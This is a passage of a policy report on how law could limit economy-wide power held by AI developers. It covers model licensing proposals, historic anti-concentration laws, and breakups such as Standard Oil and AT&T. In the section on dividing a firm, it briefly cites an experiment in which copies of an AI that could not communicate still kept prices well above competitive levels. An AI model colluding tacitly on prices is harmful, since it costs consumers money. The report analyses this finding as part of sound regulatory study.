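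Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply. The company kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Fortune also reports Waymo's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This finding supports letting the service continue, but an average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars handle freeway roadworks.

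The DMV could act without going to court or waiting for a crash, whereas the federal government needed almost four years to win its first judgment against Google over search. The DMV could also restrict part of the service without closing all of it. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

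Waymo's permit from the California DMV concerns how its cars drive, so if they drove perfectly, the DMV would have no reason to object even if Waymo carried every taxi passenger in the state.

### Permission to build or release a model

A developer that wanted one AI to run a bank, a railway and a grocery chain would need separate approvals for some of those businesses and none for others. A licence for the model itself could cover all of them. Neither the United States nor the European Union currently requires a developer to get a general licence before training or releasing a powerful model. China requires something close to such a licence for AI services offered to the public.

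President Trump signed an executive order on powerful models in June 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats this. The clause limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

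In September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

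California goes further than the federal government. Its law SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

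In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, it needs their acceptance before launch. Under official guidance, the company should ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The assessment covers political content as well as issues such as discrimination and privacy. The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public.

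Under that exemption, the example company would not need a licence for its best model if it kept the model to manage its own railway and power stations, because the licence would be required only for public release. The model would be running much of what the public depends on, although the public would never use it directly.

### Two proposals for the United States

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that covers internal use too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers must slow down enough to handle the risks. Under his proposal, developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological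 weapons.

Under this plan, the government could block commercial releases and internal training or use that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A developer might also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for such research.

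How often the government could use its power would depend on the threshold the law set. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft in which Anthropic suggested blocking a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A system would stay out of use while its application was undecided, whereas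 under Amodei's blocking power, officials would have to find an unacceptable risk and act on it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence altogether. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. Advanced AI would very probably meet that definition. If so, the example company could not lawfully use its system even in a single grocery shop, and no official could permit it to. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

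Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a reasonable objection to such a broad definition, since current models already match people at many kinds of task. A narrower definition would avoid the problem but allow more capable systems.

Both proposals concern what a model can do, and neither limits how much of the economy its owner may run. If the example company's AI passed every test for cyberattacks, biological weapons and resistance to shutdown, the company could use it in one business or in ten thousand under Amodei's plan. A start-up with no customers could have its model blocked if the model helped people make a pathogen. The ban's definition also includes systems able to disempower humanity or undermine the American government. This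 is closer to a concern about power, but it is still a test of capability, and a firm could acquire a fifth of the economy with an AI that had neither ability.

### Would licences protect the leading firms?

Critics suspect that Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, the company that wrote them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), The Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from the rules. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the FTC's Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that want both safety rules and an antitrust exemption. *When Power Writes the Rules*, an essay responding to an earlier plan by Amodei, objects to the remedy rather than the motives, arguing that it concentrates authority in those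 who already hold it.

Suppose testing, paperwork and outside evaluators cost a developer $70 million a year. That is 0.1% of the example company's $70 billion in revenue, but 70% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. The start-up may also have to stop selling while it waits for a decision, and it has fewer lawyers and less influence over how officials write the tests.

The history of American airlines gives some support to the objection. From 1938 to 1978, a company needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to run a scheduled airline between states. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the business and granted none. But an applicant had to show that the public needed another airline, and the existing airlines could argue that it did not. A developer applying for a safety licence would not have to show that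 the public needed another model, so incumbents would lose the easiest argument for keeping newcomers out. They could still press for tests that suited their own systems.

Legislators can also exempt small developers. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a high computing threshold. This protects the start-up with $100 million, at least until it grows. But those duties also wouldn't apply to a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

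A waiting period might even help rivals catch up, because the first developer to reach a new level of capability would have to stop first. At the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, the cost of matching a given model would fall by about 23% during a three-month wait. But the leader could keep selling its existing products meanwhile, and if every developer had to wait equally long at each new level, the gap between them would stay about the same.

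Anthropic's recent conduct is some evidence of sincerity. It delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, which would put it at some disadvantage if competitors carried on. Its willingness to delay also gives it a commercial reason to want a law, because a company that intends to slow down loses less if its rivals must slow down too. The rules could still be good, but voters would have to judge them by their effects, since Anthropic's motives are probably mixed and nobody outside the company can measure them.

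Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, answer the entrenchment objection by arguing that AI companies entrench themselves while regulators wait, gaining economic and political power that they can use to resist regulation. They expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards, and think that some rules could encourage innovation by companies that build on others' models. Their case is stronger for chips and cloud computing, where the OECD found high concentration, than for models, where it found a growing number of developers.

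Unlike a safety licence, the proposed rules draw on the law of railways, electricity and other utilities, which can require a company to serve all customers on equal terms, regulate its prices or keep it out of related businesses. A legislature could attach such conditions to a licence for frontier models. Under an equal-terms condition, the example company would have to sell rival banks the same model its own bank uses, at the same price.

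## Laws that limit concentration across a whole economy

An equal-terms condition would control how the example company treats rival banks, but the company could still expand into one industry after another. Merger law does not prevent this either. Lande and Vaheesan (2020), in *Preventing the Curse of Bigness Through Conglomerate Merger Legislation*, point out that all American corporations could lawfully merge until only ten remained, provided each had just 10% of every market. By their count, antitrust law stopped only 3 of the 78 largest mergers from 2015 to 2019.

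A few legislatures have tried to limit economy-wide concentration, the share of an economy that one firm or group controls. They were mostly worried about rich families and about holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, so their laws deal much better with ownership than with management by contract.

### American electricity companies

By the early 1930s a few holding companies owned most of America's private electricity suppliers, often through several layers of companies. Suppose an investor owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third. The investor controls all three but has paid for only about 13% of the third (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). GAO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, recounts fears that such groups overcharged customers and misled investors, and that no single state could regulate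 them.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 applied to companies that owned 10% or more of a utility's votes or had a "controlling influence" over its management. Unless exempt, they had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A registered company could generally keep only one connected utility system in one region, plus businesses incidental to it, with at most two layers of holding company above the utility. The SEC could order a group to sell anything outside these limits without proving harm to competition. Registered companies also needed the SEC's approval to issue securities or buy other businesses. Between 1938 and 1958, the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18.

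Enforcement later loosened. The SEC approved mergers between utilities in distant regions. GAO found that by 2005 the SEC had never treated an investor with less than 10% of the votes as a holding company, although its staff had let such investors acquire a growing list of veto rights. In 2000 Berkshire Hathaway bought about three-quarters of the economic interest in the utility owner MidAmerican while keeping its share of the votes just below 10%.

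Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Critics had argued that it was outdated, had largely achieved its aims and kept capital out of the industry. The Act did keep out some capital, and this was intended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, it had in effect restricted utility ownership to a small set of specialised companies.

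### Japan's zaibatsu

Before 1945 a few family-owned groups, the zaibatsu, ran banks, mines, shipyards and trading houses across Japan. By the end of the war, the four largest (Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda) held about a quarter of all Japanese companies' paid-up capital. Under the American occupation, a liquidation commission took over the shares of 83 holding companies and sold most of them to the public, and the families lost their management posts. A second programme, to split up large operating companies, listed 325 targets but acted against only 18, because American policy had shifted towards rebuilding the economy.

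Many of the separated companies later formed looser alliances called keiretsu, in which they held small stakes in one another and often borrowed from the same bank. No family or head office controlled a keiretsu the way families had controlled the zaibatsu, so the dissolution had a lasting effect. But the companies could still coordinate without a common owner.

The *Act on Prohibition of Private Monopolization and Maintenance of Fair Trade* (1947), Japan's main competition law, lists "preventing excessive concentration of economic power" among its methods. Section 9 originally banned all holding companies. Since 1997 it has banned only groups that cause excessive concentration. Under the competition authority's guidelines, one kind of excessive group has assets above 15 trillion yen (roughly $100 billion) and large companies in at least five major industries. Groups above lower thresholds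 must report every year, and the authority can order a group to sell shares. The authority appears never to have broken up a group under the current version, but the rule may have discouraged some groups from forming, so its effect is hard to measure.

### South Korea's business groups

South Korea has kept its family-controlled groups, such as Samsung and Hyundai, but gives them extra duties as they grow. Its Fair Trade Commission designated 102 groups, each with assets of at least 5 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion), effective May 2026, Asia Business Daily reported. These groups must disclose their ownership and get board approval for large deals among their own companies. They are also subject to rules against diverting profits to the controlling family, according to Inven Global's *Nexon Retains Top Spot Among Gaming Giants; Krafton Significantly Expands Affiliates*.

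Stricter rules apply to the 47 groups with assets above 12 trillion won, or 0.5% of GDP. Companies in these groups may not guarantee one another's debts, own shares in each other, or form new ownership loops, in which A owns part of B, B owns part of C, and C owns part of A. A family can use a loop to control companies with little of its own money. The commission can fine groups and order them to comply.

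The commission's 2025 count found 1,435 loops in five groups, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Releases Status of Share Ownership*. Sajo had 1,426 of them, while the much larger Hyundai Motor had four. KG had cut its loops from ten to two within a year. The rules have therefore made many groups simpler without making them smaller. The number of designated groups rose from 92 to 102 in a year, but this is weak evidence of a change in concentration, because the 5 trillion won threshold stays the same while the economy grows. The commission was considering linking the threshold to GDP in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Policy Advisory Committee Meeting*, but it still applied the old figure in 2026.

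### Israel's test for licences

In 2010, 24 business groups controlled companies that made up about 68% of the value of Israel's stock market, according to *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law* (Botosh, 2020), a study by the parliament's research centre. One group had seven layers of companies. With a 51% holding at every layer, its owner would have controlled the company at the bottom while having paid for less than 1% of it.

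An Israeli law passed in December 2013 gave listed companies six years to reduce their ownership pyramids to two layers. It also bars anyone from controlling both a large financial firm, with assets above 40 billion shekels, and a large non-financial one, with sales or debts above 6 billion shekels (roughly $2 billion).

The law's most unusual part concerns public assets. Before a regulator grants a "concentrated" group a right in essential infrastructure, such as electricity, railways, ports or telephones, it must consult a committee of three senior officials about the effect on the whole economy. Sales of state companies need a similar check. A group counts as concentrated if it meets any one of these conditions:

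- It is a large financial or non-financial group under the definitions above.
- It has influence in the media.
- It has at least half of an essential infrastructure market in which it operates.
- It holds at least ten licences or contracts across four or more infrastructure sectors.

The committee listed 75 such groups in September 2019 and had published 27 opinions by then or soon after. In a 2017 opinion, it opposed giving another electricity generation licence to the businessman Idan Ofer's group. Sales by just two of the group's companies equalled 3.32% of GDP, and the group held about 20 rights in nine infrastructure sectors and a stake in a television channel. In 2019 the committee agreed to further licences on condition that the group sell its media holdings and stay out of Israeli media for 25 years. An ordinary competition authority would have looked at the group's share of electricity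 generation and had no reason to consider its television stake.

All but one of the pyramids had gone by the end of 2019, and the exception was in dispute. The law was only part of the reason. Of 68 companies that removed a layer between 2010 and 2018, 31 cited financial difficulties and only 11 cited the law. The 20 largest groups' share of bank credit fell from 54.6% in 2008 to 30.4% in 2017, but the law passed five years into that period. Meanwhile, pension funds, insurers and other institutional investors raised their share of the stock market from 15.3% to 22.7%, so some power passed to firms that manage other people's money.

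### The American bill of 1979

Congress considered a general size limit on mergers in 1979 and 1980. According to Financial History (2026), a government commission had earlier proposed barring large companies from buying leading firms in unrelated industries, and Senator Edward Kennedy took up the idea. His bill, S. 600, came after the government had challenged twelve conglomerate mergers from 1974 to 1978 and lost every case, according to *International Implications of Limitations on "Aggregate Concentration"* (Boies, 1981). Boies had been chief counsel of the Senate committee that considered the bill.

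The bill would have banned mergers between companies that each had more than $2 billion in sales or assets (about $7.4 billion in 2019 prices). Companies that each had more than $350 million could have merged only if they showed that the deal would substantially improve competition or efficiency, or if they sold businesses at least as large as the one acquired. The same conditions would have applied when a large company bought a firm with 20% or more of a significant market.

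Business groups opposed the bill at Senate hearings in 1979. Boies expected it to reach the floor in the next Congress, but the Republicans won the Senate in November 1980 and Kennedy lost his position as committee chair. That probably ended the bill's chances. An economist at General Motors wrote in *Political Consequences of Conglomerate Mergers* that interest in the bill had "waned".

Lande and Vaheesan proposed a simpler version in 2020. If two merging firms each had more than $10 billion in assets, the buyer would have to sell enough assets to keep its net growth below $10 billion. A $100 billion company could buy a $14 billion one if it sold more than $4 billion of assets. They estimate that this rule would block at most 15 to 25 mergers a year. But it would still let the $100 billion company buy fifty firms with $9 billion in assets each.

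### The example company under each law

Suppose the example company built or bought its bank, railway, power stations and shops in each of these countries, at a scale above the legal thresholds.

| Law | What the company would have to do | Does it cover growth from within? | Does it cover firms run by contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 1935 | Give up either its electricity utility or its unrelated businesses | Yes, if a subsidiary holds the utility | Possibly, as a "controlling influence" |
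| Japan, Section 9 | Report, and perhaps sell shares | Probably, if subsidiaries hold the businesses | Not by contract alone |
| South Korea | Disclose its structure and avoid loops | Yes | Possibly, if it dominates their management |
| Israel, 2013 law | Give up either the bank or its other large businesses, and pass a review for new infrastructure rights | Yes, once it passes a threshold | Only if the contract amounts to control |
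| US bill of 1979 | Avoid buying very large firms | No | No |

South Korea's law has the widest coverage, but its duties are mild. An AI developer that owned all of its subsidiaries outright would have no circular shareholdings to remove and could grow to any size. Israel's law comes closest to requiring consent for economy-wide power. It would still let the developer open any number of grocery shops, though their sales would count against it when it next applied for a power-station licence.

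All these laws are hard to apply to contracts because officials must decide who controls a firm in practice. In Israel's remaining dispute, a property company cut its stake in a subsidiary called Gav-Yam to 34.9% and announced that it no longer had control. Two campaign groups replied that its stake was still far larger than anyone else's and that the company's controlling shareholder controlled Gav-Yam's board. South Korea's commission faced a similar question about the online retailer Coupang, and in April 2026 it named the founder, Bom Kim, as the group's controlling person in place of the company itself. According to MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026), the commission had found that Kim's brother held a senior role and influenced delivery policy. Officials can investigate a brother's influence by asking who attended which meetings,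 but to assess an AI's influence on a client they would need evidence of how often the client's managers reject its decisions.

### What a rule for AI would have to measure

Suppose the example company's AI manages a thousand firms in a country with a GDP of $2 trillion. Each firm has $500 million in sales, $400 million in assets and $150 million in value added (sales minus the cost of goods and services bought from others). The developer charges 1% of sales and needs $3 billion of its own assets to manage the firms. The table compares managing these firms with owning them, leaving out the developer's other business.

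| Measure | If it owns the firms | If it runs them by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $400 billion (20% of GDP) | $3 billion (0.15%) |
| Revenue | $500 billion (25%) | $5 billion (0.25%) |
| Value added | $150 billion (7.5%) | About $4 billion (0.2%) |
| Value added of all firms it manages | $150 billion (7.5%) | $150 billion (7.5%) |

Legislators like to measure companies by assets partly because assets are easy to find in company accounts. But a bank's assets are mostly loans, so a modest bank looks larger than a huge grocer, while a developer that rents its computers may look tiny. Measured by assets, the contract business would fall below South Korea's 0.5% threshold. Revenue instead makes companies such as the grocer and Walmart look too large. In 1979 the FTC suggested averaging sales and assets (Brodley 1979, *Limiting Conglomerate Mergers*). That evens out differences between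 industries, but the contract business would still come to only $4 billion.

Value added is a better measure of a firm's share of production, because it adds up across firms without double counting. But a group can move value added abroad by having its local businesses pay high licence fees to a foreign parent. Value added also falls when a firm cuts its prices, so a company that used AI to carry twice the freight at half the price per tonne would seem no larger.

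Only the last row of the table shows how much of the economy the AI runs. To use that measure, an authority would have to decide when a client has handed over its decisions. It could require firms to report who sets their prices, budgets and staffing, and how often people overrule the AI. But such figures are ambiguous. The 90% acceptance rate that Cendyn advertised for its hotel software could mean that the hotels accepted the advice without checking it or that the advice was good. The authority would also have to distinguish managing a firm from helping its staff write letters, or it would count every firm that uses a popular assistant as run by the AI.

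In *Eric Posner forsees a concentration of economic and corporate political power*, Posner compares large technology companies to the "money trust", the American banks that used their lending a century ago to influence firms in every industry without owning them. Congress eventually limited what banks could own and do. Congress could similarly bar an AI developer from managing firms in more than a few industries. This rule would not require estimating the developer's share of GDP.

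### The case for and against a size limit

*Emerging Issues with Respect to Merger Enforcement Standards* (Kolb, Large and colleagues, 1979) records a debate in which Edward Large, the chief lawyer at United Technologies, attacked the Kennedy bill. Large said his company's purchase of the lift maker Otis had nearly doubled Otis's spending on research and product improvement, and that the bill would have forbidden the purchase. He also warned that American firms would face much larger foreign rivals. Chrysler had sales of $16 billion, while its Japanese partner, the Mitsubishi group, had $44 billion.

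Large had an obvious interest, and one successful purchase does not show that conglomerates generally work well. Brodley cited research that conglomerates performed no better than other firms, and noted that they usually bought companies that were already successful. If so, a limit would sacrifice little efficiency. But that research concerned firms run by people. If Dai and Crane are right about AI, a firm that spans many industries may be much more efficient than the separate firms it replaces, and a limit could raise prices. Supporters would then need to show that its benefits outweighed this harm.

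Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. A firm with assets of $9.9 billion is no safer than one with $10.1 billion, and managers near the line might hold back investment to stay under it. Lande and Vaheesan reply that a fixed figure is clearer than present merger law, under which companies and officials spend months arguing over how to define the market. That clarity is an advantage if AI-run firms make deals faster than courts can hear cases. Like the caps on bank acquisitions, a threshold that applies only to mergers does not stop a firm from growing past it on its own. Joseph Bauer, a law professor on the same panel as Large, asked why it should matter whether a firm reached $60 billion by merger or by growing.

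The main reply to these objections is that size limits are meant to prevent political power, so low prices do not answer the concern. About 700 corporate lobbies were registered in 1978, and Boies asked what would happen to political debate if their resources passed to seventy groups, or to seven. Large said he had looked hard for big companies' political power and found only firms constrained by regulation. The Israeli committee, however, found that the Ofer group met regulators constantly and could pressure politicians through its television channel. Size alone is still a poor guide to political power, since a small broadcaster may influence more votes than a large grocer. Israel's law therefore counts media influence separately, and a similar rule could count an AI assistant that millions of voters consult.

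Brodley also gave a reason to limit mergers even when companies behave well. A large firm can often choose between several profitable plans, such as which of two towns will lose a factory, and its managers then decide what happens to people who never elected them. If one company made such choices for much of a country, Brodley thought, voters would eventually demand that officials review its decisions. Limiting mergers would be less intrusive than such reviews.

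## Breaking up or supervising a firm that already dominates

Few countries limit a firm's share of the whole economy, so officials may not act until a firm dominates several markets. They can then try to break up the firm, or leave it whole and supervise it.

An American court can break up or supervise a firm only after finding that it broke the law. If the example company reached 20% of every market lawfully, no judge could break it up. But Britain's competition authority, the CMA, can order a company to sell businesses if some feature of a market harms competition, even if nobody has broken the law. In 2009, after a two-year inquiry, the CMA's predecessor used this power to order the airport owner BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow. BAA fought the order in court, and the last sale closed in 2013.

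### Standard Oil, AT&T and IBM

The American government sued Standard Oil in November 1906. Standard was a holding company for dozens of oil firms, and at its height it refined about 90% of the country's oil. A federal court ordered its dissolution in 1909 and the Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1911, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. UPI's *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911) reported that the company had six months to comply. Five years after the suit began, Standard gave its shareholders the shares of 33 subsidiaries, most of which already had their own managers and equipment.

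At first the break-up changed little except the number of companies. John D. Rockefeller and the other shareholders each owned the same fraction of every successor, and for years the successors mostly kept to their old territories. Newer firms such as Gulf and Texaco had already cut Standard's share of refining to about two-thirds before the ruling, so the ruling was not the only cause of the competition that followed.

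In November 1974 the government sued AT&T, which owned most of the country's local telephone networks, its main long-distance lines, an equipment maker and the research centre Bell Labs. The government accused AT&T of using its local monopolies to obstruct rivals in long distance and equipment. They settled in January 1982. On January 1, 1984, just over nine years after the suit, seven new regional companies took over the local networks and had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

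After the break-up, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to about 55% in a decade. A study cited in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) found that the break-up raised telecommunications patenting by 19% between 1981 and 1990, after a decade in which patenting had stagnated or fallen. But by the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies had bought AT&T and three of the other regional companies, and had taken AT&T's name.

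The government tried to split IBM into several competing companies and failed. It sued in 1969, when IBM had 70% of the computer market. After a case involving nearly 1,000 witnesses, it dropped the suit as having no merit in January 1982, on the same day it announced its settlement with AT&T. By then IBM faced competition from makers of small computers, an industry that had barely existed when the case began.

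IBM started selling its software separately from its machines in 1969. Bove reports that Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, credits this change with "trillions of dollars of growth" and offers the IBM and AT&T cases as lessons for AI. IBM had announced the change a month before the government sued, when it knew a suit was likely. The threat of a case may therefore have done more to change IBM's conduct than the thirteen years of litigation that followed.

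### How far a firm could grow during a case

Anthropic's accounts show what such delays could mean for a fast-growing AI developer. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion on an annual basis, about 47% more than in the second. If it kept growing at that rate, the annualised figure after ten quarters would be:

$68 billion × 1.47¹⁰ ≈ $3.2 trillion

That is roughly a tenth of American GDP, which is now somewhat above $32 trillion. But GDP would grow in the meantime. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts its annual growth rate in the third quarter at 6.2% in current dollars. At that rate, GDP would be about 16% larger after ten quarters, and $3.2 trillion would be about 8.5% of it. The Google search case took about twenty quarters from the lawsuit to the final judgment.

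This calculation is not a forecast, and Anthropic's growth had already slowed. *An update on AI’s most important number*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a path on which an AI company's annual growth slows from tripling to doubling, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20–30% of mature technology firms. It adds that growth in 2026 has been astonishingly fast, perhaps because coding agents became good enough to sell widely and temporarily boosted revenue. The table compares constant growth with two slower paths.

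| Growth path | Annualised revenue after 4 quarters | After 10 quarters | As a share of US GDP by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% every quarter | $320 billion | $3.2 trillion | 8.5% |
| Triples in the first year, doubles in the second, then grows 50% a year | $204 billion | $500 billion | 1.3% |
| The quarterly growth rate shrinks by a third each quarter | $134 billion | $159 billion | 0.4% |

The last column overstates the firm's share of the economy, because it counts revenue rather than value added and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Growth is also expensive. By Nolan's figures, Anthropic's operating expenses rose by 65% in the third quarter, faster than its revenue, mostly because of computing costs. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, which suggests it still has to compete for customers. But even on the slowest path, the company would more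 than double in half the time the Google case took.

Courts can move faster. The government sued Microsoft in May 1998 over its Windows monopoly, and 25 months later, in June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered it split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other products. An appeals court threw out the order a year later, partly because Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy, and Microsoft was never broken up. A judge who hurries to keep up with an AI company would risk the same reversal.

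### Dividing a firm that one AI runs

Standard Oil and AT&T were fairly easy to divide because each was already a collection of companies. Courts have been more reluctant to split a firm that works as a single unit. In 1953 the government asked Judge Charles Wyzanski to divide United Shoe Machinery, a monopolist with one factory, one laboratory and one set of managers. Wyzanski refused, writing that the company clearly could not be cut into three viable parts, and ordered milder remedies instead. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the trial court would have to go further if those remedies had not restored competition.

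The example company's railway, shops and power stations are separate assets that a court could assign to separate owners, as with Standard Oil. But the same AI runs all of them, so in its operations the company would resemble United Shoe. After some years the grocery business might employ nobody who knew how to price its stock or plan its deliveries, so its new owners would need the AI from the first day.

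A court breaking up an AI laboratory could give every successor a complete copy of its model, which is impossible with a factory. A model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. It would be much harder to divide what produces the next model, such as the researchers and the chips. By Goldstein and Salib's figure, the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. If a court split the laboratory into four, each with a quarter of the budget, each would reach a given level roughly sixteen months later than the undivided laboratory would have. If one successor kept the whole laboratory instead, the other three would soon depend on it for new models.

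The successors might also keep acting alike. Suppose the company has 80% of grocery sales and two rivals have 10% each, so the HHI is 6,600. A court divides the company's shops equally among four new chains. The HHI falls to 1,800, and by that measure the market is no longer highly concentrated. But each chain has a copy of the same AI, with the same habits of reasoning. In the pricing experiment by Riemer and colleagues, two copies that could not communicate still captured 44% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Four chains would probably find it harder than two to keep prices high, but a court that relied on the HHI could not tell how much of the monopoly had survived. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would not apply unless the chains had made an agreement.

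A court could make the successors buy their AI from different developers. This would work well if several developers offered similar models, as they do today. If one model was far ahead, three of the four chains would have to use a worse one, and their customers would be worse off. The break-up would then do the most harm when the firm's lead was largest.

### Compulsory licensing

A court can also leave the firm whole and make it share its technology. The best precedent is an earlier case against AT&T, which the government brought in 1949 and settled in 1956. The settlement required AT&T to license its patents without royalties. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) reports that more than 7,800 patents became available, that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and that the decree helped create the American semiconductor industry. The case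 revealed that AT&T had invented an answering machine and a speakerphone but kept them off the market for fear of harming its existing business.

Watzinger and colleagues, the economists who measured the increase, found no such effect within telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the network and could keep rivals out. The licences helped firms that did not have to compete with AT&T. If a court made the example company license its model, a rival bank could use it to assess loans, but a rival grocer might still be unable to get its goods onto the company's trains.

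Compulsory licensing also suits AI models less well than patents. A patent is already public, so AT&T gave up no secrets by licensing its patents. A developer that hands its model's weights to dozens of firms cannot get them back, and a thief could steal them from any of those firms. This is a security risk if the model can find flaws in other people's software. A court could instead require the developer to let rivals use the model through the developer's own servers. The developer could then cut off misuse, but it could also see what its rivals were doing with the model and would still decide when they got the next version.

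The 1956 settlement also barred AT&T from every industry outside telecommunications until the break-up in 1984, and this term matters more for an expanding firm. AT&T therefore stayed out of the commercial computer business, although its laboratory had invented the transistor. A similar order would confine the example company to selling AI. The public would lose whatever the company could have done better than existing banks and railways, and that loss may be large if Dai and Crane are right about AI's economies of scale and scope.

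### Separating developers from the businesses that use AI

A legislature could impose the same kind of separation on a whole industry without waiting for a lawsuit. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods they had an interest in. Otherwise, a railway that owned coal mines could have denied competing mines the wagons they needed. They propose separating cloud computing from the AI businesses that rely on it. Corrigan suggests using antitrust suits to impose this separation on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together control about two-thirds of the cloud market. Each can use its own computers at cost and spend its cloud profits on AI, while most competing developers pay a markup.

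Applied one stage further down the supply chain, such a rule would forbid an AI developer from owning a bank, a railway or a grocery chain. It would stop the example company even if it held only 20% of every market, because nobody would have to define a market or prove that the company had monopoly power. It would also be comparatively easy to enforce, because finding out whether the company owns a bank is easier than inspecting its prices and service to see whether it treats rival banks fairly.

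The Hepburn Act also shows how such a rule can fail. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act still let a railway carry the coal of a separate company in which it merely held shares, so railways could keep their mines by putting them into subsidiaries. An AI developer could avoid a ban on ownership even more easily by managing other people's banks and shops for a fee. The rule would have to cover management contracts too, and someone would have to decide when advice becomes management.

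### Orders while a case is pending

Interim orders are the quickest remedy. In October 2019 the European Commission ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusive contracts with its customers, four months after opening an investigation. Italy's order against Meta over WhatsApp came about two months after the announcement of the new terms. American judges can grant preliminary injunctions, but they do so less readily in monopoly cases. In December 1997 Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop forcing computer makers to take its browser with Windows, but an appeals court reversed the decision within seven months.

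All these orders stopped particular conduct, but none prevented the firm from growing. A more useful order for a company run by AI might keep a later break-up possible. An authority could order the example company to run its railway and its shops on separate systems, with separate records and enough human managers to operate each business alone, much as the CMA keeps merged businesses apart during a review. The company would lose some of the savings from coordination during the case, perhaps for years, and it might turn out to have done nothing wrong. A judge would therefore want strong evidence at the start of the case, when the authority is likely to have the least.

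### Crane's three responses

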